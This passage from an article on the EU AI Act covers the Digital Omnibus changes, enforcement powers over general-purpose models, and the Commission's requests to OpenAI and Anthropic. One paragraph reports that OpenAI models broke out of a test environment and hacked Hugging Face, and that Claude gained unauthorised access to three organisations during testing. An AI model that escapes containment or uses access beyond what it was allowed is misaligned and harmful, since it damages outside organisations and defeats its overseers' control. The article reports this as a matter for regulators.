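This is an odd result for the governments that in 2023 wanted to regulate only uses of AI. The rules they opposed now apply, and most of the rules they preferred will take effect more than two years later. The part of the law written in a hurry also applied to companies before the part that took years to prepare, the opposite of what one might expect from the complaints about haste.

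Castro can still point to the delay as a sign that Europe moved too soon. That argument is fair for the high-risk rules, although the stated reason for the delay was missing paperwork and institutions, not any discovery about the technology. The CCIA's prediction of an exodus has less support. Mistral, the company most often named as likely to suffer, stayed in Paris and kept growing.

Critics of the Omnibus disagree about how much it changed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only bought time. An independent online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says that "nothing already in force was rolled back". That is nearly right, but companies had been required since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI, and they now only have to take measures to support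 staff in learning about it.

The Omnibus also made the law stricter in places. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, neither of which was on the 2023 list of bans. Another change clarifies when the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, supervises a system that a developer builds on its own model. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the exceptions where national authorities remain in charge, including law enforcement and financial institutions.

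### The first test of enforcement

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information and access to a model, run its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), Euronews wrote that these powers made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff at the time.

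OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

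Some headlines that month described this as an investigation. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

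The cases may depend on an exemption that received little attention in 2023. According to the Commission's guide, the Act does not cover research and development before a developer releases a model. Yet the Commission told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The hacks happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

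Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that this is difficult because the Act is product legislation and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market". It is therefore unclear how far the AI Office's powers reach when an unreleased model damages a real system. Benifei believes the powers are sufficient and the Office mainly needs political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but points out that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model.
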